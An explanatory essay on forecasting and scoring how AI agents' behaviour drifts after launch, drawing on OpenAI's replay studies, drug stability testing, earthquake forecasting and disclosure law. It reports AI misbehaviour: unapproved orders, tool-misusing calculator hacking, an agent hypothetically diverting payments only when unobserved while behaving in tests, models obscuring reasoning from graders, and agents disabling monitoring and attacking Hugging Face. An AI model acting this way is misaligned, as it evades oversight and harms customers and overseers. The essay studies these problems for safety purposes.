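The team's third prediction was that the audit would find no new kind of misbehaviour, and it found none. How reassuring this is depends on how well the audit detects misbehaviour. When the team applied it in hindsight to a replay of GPT-5.1, they found that it would have caught calculator hacking before that model's release. But calculator hacking is only one behaviour and was fairly common at the time, so this doesn't show that the audit would catch rarer ones.

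### Environment and traffic

A replay can go wrong because it doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works, such as its tools, or because people have different conversations with the new model. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran a further replay after launch, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Then

observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / rate in the further replay) × (rate in the further replay / forecast)

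The first factor is the error from the environment, since the model and the conversations are the same on both sides. The second is the error from the change in traffic. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, they partly cancel.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Calculator hacking consists of misusing a tool, so it makes sense that it was hard to reproduce. The team sees this as good news, because engineers can make a replay more realistic but can't control what people will ask.

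The team could measure GPT-5.4's environment error only after launch, when real conversations with the model existed. But a developer can measure the previous model's error beforehand and try to use it to correct the new model's forecast. When GPT-5.2 answered messages from its own conversations, the replay showed harassment in 37.6 replies per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast of 36.5 by the same proportion gives 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. Across the nine kinds of content that the older tests cover, this correction would have improved four forecasts, worsened three and hardly changed two, so the environment error doesn't carry over reliably from one model to the next.

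This difficulty would be worse in a compressed run. A replay starts from a real conversation and can go wrong only in one reply, but a simulated purchasing assistant may act on an unrealistic tool result, write a note about it, and be influenced by that note for weeks.

### The next forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts with new models. In April 2026 it gave estimates for GPT-5.5, but called the method "still experimental" and said that its biases were sometimes significant. Three months later, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly score those estimates, because it had changed the replay system so much that the new measurements of GPT-5.5's real conversations were no longer comparable with the old forecasts.

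The changes seem to have made the replays more accurate. When GPT-5.5 answered messages from its own conversations, the replayed rates of disallowed content differed from the real rates by a median factor of 1.2. This is the environment error for a model already in use, so a forecast for a new model could be further off. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40% and disallowed responses about mental health would fall by about 40%.

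A developer can improve its method and still score an earlier forecast if it keeps the old data pipeline and grader working and measures the outcome with both the old and new methods.

### Changes within a single deployment

The difference between two models at launch is not a measure of how one agent changes over time. Williams and colleagues' method could estimate the purchasing assistant's 2% rate of unapproved orders at launch, but it could not predict the rise to 5.8%, which depends on notes the assistant writes after launch and on how managers react to what it does.

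The team compared how much weekly rates changed within each deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next, leaving out weeks with unusually few conversations. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more within a deployment than between successive ones, but the largest changes came with new models. The comparison excludes GPT-5.4 because its data cover too short a period.

This could have happened without the models drifting. The team cautions that OpenAI updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments during the deployments. People's requests change too, for example when school terms begin. Chance must also play some part, because the GPT-5 sample comes to only about 15,000 conversations a week. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would show up once or twice in a typical week, so its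 weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero.

A forecast that is correct at launch can be out of date within weeks. The GPT-5.4 forecasts give one average for days 7 to 21, so they would score about the same whether the rate stayed at 30 per 100,000 or climbed from 20 to 40, although the climb would worry a developer much more. A drift forecast needs several checkpoints. The developer also needs a record of every change to the system prompt to tell whether an agent has learned something or received new instructions.

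The team drew the more limited practical lesson that replays should probably start from the most recent conversations. It had sampled GPT-5.2's conversations from a period of more than seven weeks, hoping that a broader sample would be less affected by seasonal changes.

### What a test with memory would need

Developers could adapt the replay method to agents with memory by saving the contents of the memory store along with each conversation. The developer of the purchasing assistant could then give a new model last year's requests together with the notes the old model had at the time. Because the old model wrote those notes, this would test what happens when a new model takes over an experienced assistant, like the model replacements in AgingBench. It would not show which notes the new model would have written itself.

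The replay would still end before the manager could react to an order, and it would miss very rare events. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI has extended replay to its coding agents, whose work looks more like the purchasing assistant's. For GPT-5.5, it replayed the last turn of internal coding sessions and estimated that the new model would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results again compare one model with another. In late September OpenAI added an appendix to the card about "dots", always-on agents based on Astra. How such an agent behaves after three months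 could matter as much as how it compares with its predecessor. Outsiders would find it hard to forecast this themselves, since Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that replays of public chats were least accurate for the behaviours most closely tied to agents' work.

A complete test of an agent with memory would need a compressed run, a forecast of change that the developer fixes before seeing the outcome, then months of real use and a published score. None of the studies described so far did all of this. Zhu and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues, worked only in the laboratory. Andon Labs did not use its simulation to forecast how the shop's agent would change. Zhan and colleagues scored predictions about a simulator's failures, not about changes in an agent. Williams and colleagues come closest on registration and scoring, because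 they made forecasts for an actual product and checked them against hundreds of thousands of real conversations. But their method has no compressed run, which is the part that would have to predict what an agent learns.

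## What a track record would establish

Suppose a developer ran such a test for every agent it launched over several years and published all the forecasts with their scores. This record could support three conclusions that a single forecast can't. The first is that sessions in a compressed run convert reliably into weeks of service from one launch to the next. The second is that the developer's stated uncertainty is accurate, so that its 90% intervals contain the outcome about nine times in ten. The third is that the developer understands its agents well enough to predict what they will do in conditions it has not tried.

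Two successful forecasts for customers with very different habits can be better evidence about the clock than five for customers with similar habits. Another launch of the purchasing assistant at 20 sessions a week would hardly distinguish the session clock from the consolidation clock, because their forecasts for week 12 are nearly the same. The forecasts would differ more for customers who run only five sessions a week. By week 12 their instances would have handled 60 sessions, so the session clock would forecast a rate of 4.1% from the laboratory curve. The consolidation clock would still forecast 6.0%, because consolidation runs every night however many sessions there are.

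### How many forecasts it takes

If a developer's intervals have a true coverage of c and the forecasts are independent, the chance that all of n intervals contain the outcome is cⁿ. The lowest coverage compatible with a perfect record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

After ten successes out of ten, the bound is only 74%, so the intervals might still miss a quarter of the time.

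| 90% intervals that contained the outcome | Lower bound on true coverage | Chance of doing at least this well if true coverage is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 61% | 74% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% | 68% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 12% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% | 5% |

It takes 29 straight successes to raise the 95% lower confidence bound on coverage to 90%, and a forecaster whose true coverage is exactly 90% would have such a streak only 5% of the time. Counting hits is better for detecting overconfidence than for confirming that intervals are good, because four or more misses in ten forecasts would happen only about 1% of the time if true coverage were 90%.

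Showing that a method beats its baseline takes a similar number of comparisons. A method no better than its baseline would still win at least eight of ten comparisons 5.5% of the time, and at least nine about 1% of the time.

All these figures assume that forecasts are independent, but forecasts for twenty behaviours from one launch are not. They share a laboratory clock, simulated users and often a grader, so one mistake can make many of them wrong. In OpenAI's test on GPT-5.4, eight of the eleven forecasts for disallowed content were too low and two were too high. Williams and colleagues attribute part of their error to a fixed bias in the replay. The design effect gives a rough estimate of how much information is lost. If the correlation between behaviours is 0.2, twenty of them provide about as much information as four independent tests, and the bound for a perfect score falls from 86%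 to about 49%. If the correlation is 0.5, they provide about as much as two tests, and the bound is about 21%. Forecasts for several checkpoints in one launch are not independent either.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

The idea of judging developers by their predictions is older than the GPT-5.4 test. In April 2024, Alan Chan proposed "prediction evaluations" in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI. A developer sees a model's results on some tests and predicts its results on others, and a judge scores the predictions. Chan argues that a developer who can't predict how a model will do on further tests probably can't predict how it will behave in the real world either.

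Chan gives the example of a regulator that must approve high-risk models before release. The regulator builds new tests like the developer's own, but with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer. The developer can't run the tests and must predict whether the model will succeed at each one. If the predictions are little better than guessing, the regulator has reason to trust the developer's safety claims less. It could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring, or block the release until the developer predicts better.

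Much of the work in Chan's scheme goes into keeping the developer from seeing the answers. A drift forecast made before launch avoids this problem because nobody can run week 12 of a deployment in advance. It also tests whether laboratory findings carry over to real use, which has to be inferred under Chan's scheme. But Chan's scheme gives results much sooner, and a developer could use it to practise, for example by predicting how an assistant will behave after 240 simulated sessions with an unfamiliar set of managers and then running those sessions.

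Chan raises two doubts about whether prediction evaluations are worthwhile. The first is that a developer might do better to skip the predictions and run a wider range of tests. This objection is weaker for drift forecasts, because more laboratory tests can't show whether the laboratory resembles deployment. The second is that everyone may predict about equally badly, in which case individual scores would be little help in judging who understands their models. Too few drift forecasts have been scored to compare developers, so this remains possible.

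Chan suggests judging a score by comparing it with that of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. For the purchasing assistant, the group could know the memory design and the 2% rate at launch but not the results of the compressed run. If the developer's forecasts are no better than the group's, the developer has learned little from the run.

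### What a good record can conceal

A developer can build a nearly perfect record by forecasting rates that hardly move. If an assistant's rate of wrong delivery addresses has been 1% in every launch, a forecast of 1% will usually be right, even without a compressed run. Scoring forecasts against a baseline that assumes no change exposes this, because the 1% forecast does no better than the baseline.

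Selective publication is harder to detect. Suppose a developer's 90% intervals contain the outcome only half the time. After twenty launches, the developer has about ten successes. If it publishes only those, readers will calculate a lower bound of 74% on coverage that is actually 50%. The calculation is valid only if the list of forecasts is complete, so it matters who holds the forecasts before the outcomes are known.

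Even a complete and honest record shows only how well a method works for the kind of agent it was applied to. Williams and colleagues caution that their results across GPT-5 models are not evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what models can do. A new memory design could be such a change. The old record would still give some evidence about the parts that stayed the same, such as the simulated managers, but the developer should widen its forecast intervals and start a new record.

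### Rare events and agents that recognise a test

Ordinary drift comes from everyday experience, which a compressed run can sample thousands of times. Successful forecasts of this drift are evidence that the run reproduces common situations well, but their success hardly depends on whether the run includes rare ones. Suppose the purchasing assistant has ten launches of 48,000 sessions each and never pays a fraudulent invoice. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one in 160,000 sessions. If it were, a larger launch, with 1,000 instances for twelve weeks, would produce one or two such payments on average. After a single launch without an incident, forecasts of one in a million and one in 200,000 would score almost the same.

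Replays and compressed runs miss such rare events too. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the skewed sample. Anthropic has tried extrapolation, and found that the risk from the most dangerous queries follows a power law as the number of queries grows, so a small evaluation can be used to forecast the worst behaviour in a deployment many times larger. Both approaches need test inputs that trigger the failure at least occasionally. In an agent with memory, the trigger may be a particular series of events over several weeks, which neither approach was designed to sample.

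More data would not solve the problem of an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A purchasing assistant might be willing to divert a payment when it is confident that nobody is checking, but not do so in the laboratory because it suspects a test. Its unapproved orders and memory errors would still follow the forecast curve, because it has no reason to hide them. Ten good forecasts of those behaviours are about as likely with this assistant as with a trustworthy one, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

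Some evidence suggests that tests prompt different reasoning than real use does. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

The grader is a further weakness. Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it intends to deceive, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their reasoning. If a grader misses the same misconduct in the laboratory and after deployment, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be wrong.

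### How drug companies check a shelf life

Drug companies also use accelerated tests to make claims about a period they have not yet observed. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and manufacturers agree on technical standards, published a new guideline on stability testing on 26 November 2026, according to the publisher GMP-Verlag. The FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), the US release of the April 2025 draft, explains how accelerated tests support such claims.

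A company normally stores at least three batches of a drug under the conditions on its label and measures how they change. It also tests the drug under harsher conditions. If the results are good enough, the company can propose a shelf life somewhat longer than its ordinary storage data cover. This assumes that the drug will keep changing in the same way, but according to the draft, the data can't confirm that beyond the period they cover. The company is therefore expected to verify the shelf life as real-time results come in.

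How far a company may extrapolate depends on the kind of drug. The draft has a decision tree for synthetic chemicals, which have many measured properties that change at a roughly constant rate. According to the draft, the tree is unsuitable for biological products such as therapeutic proteins, which degrade by different mechanisms. Regulators who accepted drift forecasts could similarly set separate rules for agents that keep notes and for agents that update their weights.

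The method for setting a drug's shelf life also carries over. A drug company finds the earliest time at which a 95% confidence limit, rather than the best estimate, crosses the acceptable level. Suppose a customer will tolerate 6% unapproved orders. In the sample entry, the median stays below 6% for all twelve weeks, but the upper end of the 90% interval passes it around week 2. Under this rule, the developer would get permission for about two weeks, then measure the live rate and apply for more time. When drug batches differ too much to combine, the shelf life can't exceed what the worst batch supports. For agents, the customers whose assistants drift fastest would set that limit.

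The draft sets out a procedure but doesn't report how often extrapolated shelf lives turned out to be right, so it gives no error rate for comparison. Shelf life is also easier to forecast than an agent's behaviour. A drug company can use a label to tell people to keep tablets below a certain temperature, but a label can't make managers read requests carefully. An agent can also change how people behave and then change in response, which tablets don't do. And a company may make the same tablet for decades, so the results of a three-year study still apply when they arrive, whereas an agent's developer may have replaced the model several times by then.

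### What earthquake forecasters learned

Seismologists do have a record of scored forecasts. It began with a competition to forecast earthquakes in California. Lee, Turcotte and colleagues call it the first of its kind in *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (2011). According to *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013), scientists fitted their models to data from before 2006, then submitted the number of earthquakes they expected in each small area and range of magnitudes over the next five years.

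Attempts to improve on the winner, a model known as HKJ, show why testing on future earthquakes matters. Researchers combined HKJ with other models and fitted the combinations to the earthquakes of the competition period. Some did significantly better than HKJ on those earthquakes, even after an Akaike-based penalty for extra parameters. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, then tested 16 combinations on the 40 earthquakes of the following ten years, and none was significantly better than HKJ. They think the fitted relationships were unstable over time. Similarly, a drift model that fits past launches well, even with a penalty for complexity, could forecast future launches worse than its developer expects.

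A model can also forecast successfully without capturing why a system behaves as it does, although *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* (2010) calls successful prediction a strong indication that a system is well understood. HKJ works by smoothing the locations of past earthquakes, mostly small ones, yet it outperformed models built on measurements of how the ground deforms. Likewise, a developer who has seen five similar assistants level off near 6% can forecast the sixth without knowing the cause. Forecasts for altered conditions, such as a monthly memory wipe or a different consolidation schedule, are a better test of understanding.

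The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) later ran models that issued a new forecast every midnight. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) scored 51,625 of these forecasts from 27 models. Between 2007 and 2018, 597 earthquakes of at least magnitude 3.95 struck the region. The main analysis covers 21 models, and three of its findings are relevant to AI agents.

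The usual uncertainty ranges were too narrow. When the researchers assumed that earthquakes occur independently, the total number of earthquakes was consistent with only two of the 21 models. But earthquakes trigger aftershocks, so they cluster. With a distribution that allows for more variation, the total was consistent with 20 of the 21. Unapproved orders cluster in much the same way when they come from a few badly affected instances. A wider distribution also makes a test easier to pass, so a developer should choose the distribution before seeing the outcomes.

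The earthquake models did worst when it mattered most, on the days when four major bursts of earthquakes began. Every available forecast for those days was too low. During two quiet weeks in 2018, more than 80% of the models gave an accurate range for the daily earthquake count, which was between zero and one. More than 80% also matched the daily counts in the two weeks after three of the bursts. Forecasts for agents that change in jumps may likewise be poor at predicting when a jump happens and better at predicting what follows. A single score averaged over all days would hide this difference.

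The record also helped researchers find and fix faults. Two versions of one model differed only in how they spread risk across the map, and the newer version did significantly better from 2013 to 2016, so the researchers could credit the improvement to that change. Another model's forecast files implied a long-term earthquake rate roughly 4,600 times the one its creators had reported, and Bayona, Serafini and colleagues recommend a review of its code. Such work depends on a complete archive. According to *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), CSEP keeps the original forecasts and data so anyone can repeat the scoring with newer tests. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes a database with models from nine research groups.

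An agent's developer will have far fewer chances to test its forecasts than earthquake forecasters have had. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) could test the same model every day for years, because the faults under California barely change in a decade and earthquakes don't respond to forecasts. A developer who launches four agents a year needs two and a half years to collect ten launches, and those will probably include several models and memory designs. An agent's logs also usually belong to the company whose forecast is being scored, whereas seismologists get their outcomes from an independent monitoring network.

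### Deciding on one forecast, on ten, and after misses

A track record is most useful for a decision if it gives the size of past errors, measured for each launch as the observed rate divided by the forecast rate. If the launches are comparable, each is equally likely to have the highest ratio, so the next launch has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having a higher ratio than all n earlier launches.

After one good forecast, that chance is one in two. The developer has reason to keep using the method, but not to remove a spending cap because of it. A customer might let the assistant make purchases that are easy to return, while keeping its own count of unapproved orders. A regulator should not relax any requirement yet, though it could ask for the next forecast in advance.

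After ten launches, there is a one in eleven chance that the next observed rate will be a higher multiple of its forecast than any so far. Suppose the highest multiple so far is 1.5. With a forecast of 5.8%, the developer can plan for 8.7% and accept a risk of about 9% that the true figure will be higher. The developer still won't know how much higher, and one of OpenAI's forecasts was too low by a factor of 21. A customer could use the 8.7% to set a budget for mistakes. A regulator could reasonably allow longer periods between inspections, provided that the memory design stays the same and the permission covers only the kinds of behaviour in the record. For fraud or sabotage, the regulator would need other evidence, such as hard limits on what the agent can do.

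The regulator would also have to check for inflated forecasts. Underestimating a harm is usually worse than overestimating it, but Chan notes that penalising underestimates more heavily gives developers a reason to forecast too high. One of Chan's remedies is to look for consistent overestimation across many predictions, which requires a track record. If a developer reports its medians honestly, about half of them will be too high, and all ten in a record of ten would be too high only once in 1,024 such records.

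A forecaster whose intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time still has a 65% chance of at least one miss in ten forecasts, so a regulator who punished every miss would encourage developers to register very wide intervals. It makes more sense to look for what the misses have in common. Luo and colleagues want the official record of a policy simulation to show who chose the scenarios, who validated the results and what the simulation can't capture, and the same details would help here. If a developer's forecasts were too low each time a new model replaced the old one during a deployment, the regulator could require a fresh compressed run and a smaller launch after every such change. It could still accept the developer's forecasts for deployments where the model stays the same.

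## Why developers rarely publish such forecasts

No developer appears to have published a registered drift forecast and its score. The simplest explanation is that few have made one, because compressed runs of agents with memory are new and no customer or regulator requires the results. Other explanations come from what developers have said about related work and from outsiders' guesses about developers' interests.

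### Reasons developers have given

Scoring a forecast requires records of real use, which are private. Sheahan and Carroll write that AI companies usually can't share users' conversations with academics or safety organisations, so the most informative evidence about a model often stays with the company that built it. But a developer can publish a rate and a score without releasing any conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, so privacy better explains why outsiders can't check forecasts than why developers don't publish them. Privacy is a larger obstacle for agents sold to businesses, because the customer may own the logs and memory store, and the developer may need permission even to count unapproved orders.

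Products also change while people use them. ChatGPT's system prompt changed during the study by Williams and colleagues, though they treat such changes as a difficulty for the analysis, not as a reason to keep results private. A developer who wanted a clean score for the purchasing assistant would have to leave its instructions unchanged for twelve weeks, making customers wait that long for improvements.

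Compressed runs cost money too. OpenAI says its replay method needs a one-time investment in infrastructure, after which it can reuse old conversations and existing graders. Compressed runs can reuse less, because each new agent has to work through its own sessions. The plan for the purchasing assistant has 70 runs of 240 sessions, or 16,800 sessions. Giving the agent 50 probes at each of eight checkpoints in every run adds 28,000 tasks. The total of about 45,000 is close to the 48,000 sessions that 200 customers would generate in twelve weeks, so a small company might struggle to justify the expense. For a company with 100,000 customers, the same experiment would equal about 0.2% of twelve weeks' use.

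Anthropic has given the clearest account of a competitive reason for withholding information, though the information was not a forecast of this kind. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that the details could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he called the details commercially sensitive and said that releasing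 them would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

The argument has some force. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing its causes can add to the danger, and a company can sincerely believe this while also profiting from the secrecy. But the argument applies more to some parts of a drift forecast than to others. The purchasing assistant's registered entry comes with its full instructions, tool list and memory software, which a competitor could copy and an attacker could study for weaknesses. The assistant's memory stores contain customers' supplier prices. A developer has good reasons to keep all of this confidential, but those reasons hardly apply to the forecast of 5.8% or to the rate the developer later measures. When xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, it argued that such data are "valuable precisely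 because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), but it would be hard to argue the same about a percentage.

### Reasons outsiders can only infer

A developer may replace a model before a long forecast about it comes due. OpenAI released the four models in Williams and colleagues' study between 7 August 2025 and 5 March 2026, an average of one every ten weeks, so a twelve-week forecast registered at each launch would usually have come due after the next model was out. By then the developer's staff are working on the successor, and few customers care how the old model turned out. Business customers may keep an older model for longer, so this reason is weaker for agents like the purchasing assistant.

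Publishing a forecast that turns out to be wrong is also embarrassing, and even an accurate forecast can hurt sales. A customer who reads that an assistant will place 5.8% of over-limit orders without approval may choose a competitor that has never measured the problem and gives no figure, although the competitor's assistant could be worse.

Embarrassment doesn't stop every developer from publishing. OpenAI published its errors on GPT-5.4, including the rate it got wrong by a factor of 21, and Williams and colleagues recommend putting forecasts and their later scores in system cards. But these errors were easier to publish than some would be. The worst concerned a model that used its browser as a calculator, which is unlikely to frighten customers or attract a lawsuit, and OpenAI published the results in June, when GPT-5.5 had already been released. A company might be less willing to report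 that its current agent had made twenty times as many unauthorised payments as predicted.

Fear of liability is a plausible motive, but no developer has publicly given it as a reason for not publishing drift forecasts. American negligence law broadly asks whether a careful company would have foreseen a harm and taken precautions. In a well-known formula from 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

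cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

A drift forecast supplies the probability. In twelve weeks, the purchasing assistant's 200 instances handle about 24,000 over-limit orders, and the laboratory curve implies that more than 1,100 of them will go out without approval. Wiping the memory every four weeks would prevent about 300 of those. If an unapproved order costs the customer $50 on average, the wipes would save $15,000. A customer's lawyer could argue that the developer should have wiped the memories if the total cost, including the value of any useful knowledge lost, was less than $15,000.

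### California's suit against OpenAI

A current lawsuit shows how a government can use a developer's own warnings against it, although the case doesn't involve a numerical forecast. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

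Bonta supports this partly with OpenAI's own statements, including nearly a decade of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cites OpenAI's reports in autumn 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

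Keeping quiet might not have protected OpenAI. Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of refusing to give investigators details of other incidents. Florida has also sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accuses it of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). If the purchasing assistant's developer advertised that the assistant always asks for approval but kept the 5.8% forecast to itself, the developer would probably be worse off in court than if it had told customers about the forecast.

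Keeping a forecast private offers limited protection, since investigators can demand internal documents. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer not to make the forecast at all, but a customer could then argue that a careful developer would have checked for problems. A developer who forecast the problem, warned customers and set a spending cap would have evidence of that care. It isn't clear whether forecasts would increase or reduce liability overall, and the California case may not settle the question. The suit is too recent to explain why developers published no drift forecasts before November 2026, though it could discourage publication from now on.

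### What current rules require

None of the main rules for advanced AI models clearly requires a drift forecast. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can manage systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code have to model how a harmful scenario might unfold after deployment, estimate its probability and severity, and consider what they learn from monitoring the model in use.

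An estimate of the probability of a future harm is a kind of forecast. Under the code, developers should also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier, which is a forecast about capabilities. But a developer can make both estimates without predicting how an agent's habits will change by week 12, or publishing a score for such a prediction afterwards. Some changes in habits, such as ordering too much printer paper, would not be systemic risks anyway.

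California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't clearly cover an agent whose behavior drifts as its memory accumulates. After three months of work, the purchasing assistant may behave quite differently, but it still runs on the model it had at launch, so its developer has not deployed a new or modified one.

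The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't compel a developer to make or publish a forecast. ETV Bharat reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

### Planned changes to medical AI

Medical regulation comes closer to requiring a commitment in advance. The US FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a new device. Under its guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

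Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans, and wants to retrain it later on images from a new type of scanner. In its plan, the company could specify the kind of data it will use and require the new version to find at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set. If the new version finds 88%, the company can't release it under the plan.

The company promises that no version below 90% will reach patients, but it doesn't have to predict what the retrained version will score, as it would in a forecast. Nobody decides to make an agent drift, so to bring drift under such a plan, the purchasing assistant's developer could treat each month's accumulated memory as a new version of the product. It would probe a copy of every instance after four weeks and wipe the memory of any instance that fails. That would limit the harm even if every forecast were wrong, but it would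 give less warning than a good forecast, because an instance could behave badly for weeks before its next test.

The FDA's plans also give manufacturers a commercial reason to commit themselves, since with an authorised plan they don't have to submit an application for every update. Developers of ordinary AI agents have no such reason, because they can already change their products without seeking approval.

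### Sealed forecasts, summary scores and delays

A developer could give its forecast to an outside auditor before launch, let the auditor measure the outcome, and publish only the result. Large companies have accepted something similar. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents that AI companies use internally. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

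An auditor with access to private data can also correct a public account that is misleading in ways its readers could not detect. METR read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models covered were low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

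A weakness of this arrangement is that the company decides what to remove. In the pilot study, METR stated that the companies' redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report said so. In the November assessment, most of the key evidence was missing, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on it. An agreement about drift forecasts could go further by listing, before launch, what the developer may not remove, such as the number of forecasts, the predicted and observed rates, and the scores. The developer could still keep the memory design secret.

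Developers could give their forecasts to a government office confidentially instead of publishing them. According to Plural Policy, a site that tracks legislation, California's SB 53 already provides for large developers to submit their summaries of catastrophic risk this way, and exempts those summaries from public-records requests. The state could extend this to drift forecasts.

Sealing a forecast does little to limit liability, because a court may still order the developer to hand it over. Legislators could protect registered forecasts from use as evidence, much as a 2005 US law generally protects reports on medical errors that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations. But this might also shield a developer who foresaw serious harm and did nothing. A narrower rule could protect the forecast only if the developer had shown it to customers or a regulator before launch.

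In a note that PulseAugur summarises, METR acknowledges that a duty to disclose risks may encourage developers not to look for them. A duty to make a forecast avoids part of this problem, since a developer can't comply by remaining ignorant. The developer could still run a careless experiment and register a very wide interval, so the rule would need to require a minimum number of runs or use a score that penalises wide intervals.

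A developer could reveal less by publishing only summary scores, such as that nine of its ten intervals contained the outcome and that its median error was a factor of 1.3, without describing the agents. But a good median can hide one disastrous miss, so the summary should include the largest error and the kind of behaviour it concerned. An industry body could pool several companies' scores to find out whether compressed runs work in general. This would spare individual companies embarrassment but would not help a customer choose between them. If the pool had only two companies, each could work out the other's average from the pooled result and its own scores.

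Delaying publication helps most with developers' concerns about competition and embarrassment. Six months after launch, a memory design is less of a secret and the agent may have a successor. OpenAI's measurement window for GPT-5.4 closed in late March 2026, and the results appeared less than twelve weeks later, so the delay can be short. The developer should fix the publication date when it registers the forecast, so that it can't postpone a bad result indefinitely. Even a fixed delay leaves the first customers without the information when they need it, so the auditor should be able to warn them early if the live rate passes an agreed limit.

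### Tests on public conversations

Outsiders could do without a developer's cooperation if they had public data that resembled real use. OpenAI tested this with WildChat, a set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let the collectors publish their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's real traffic. The estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations.

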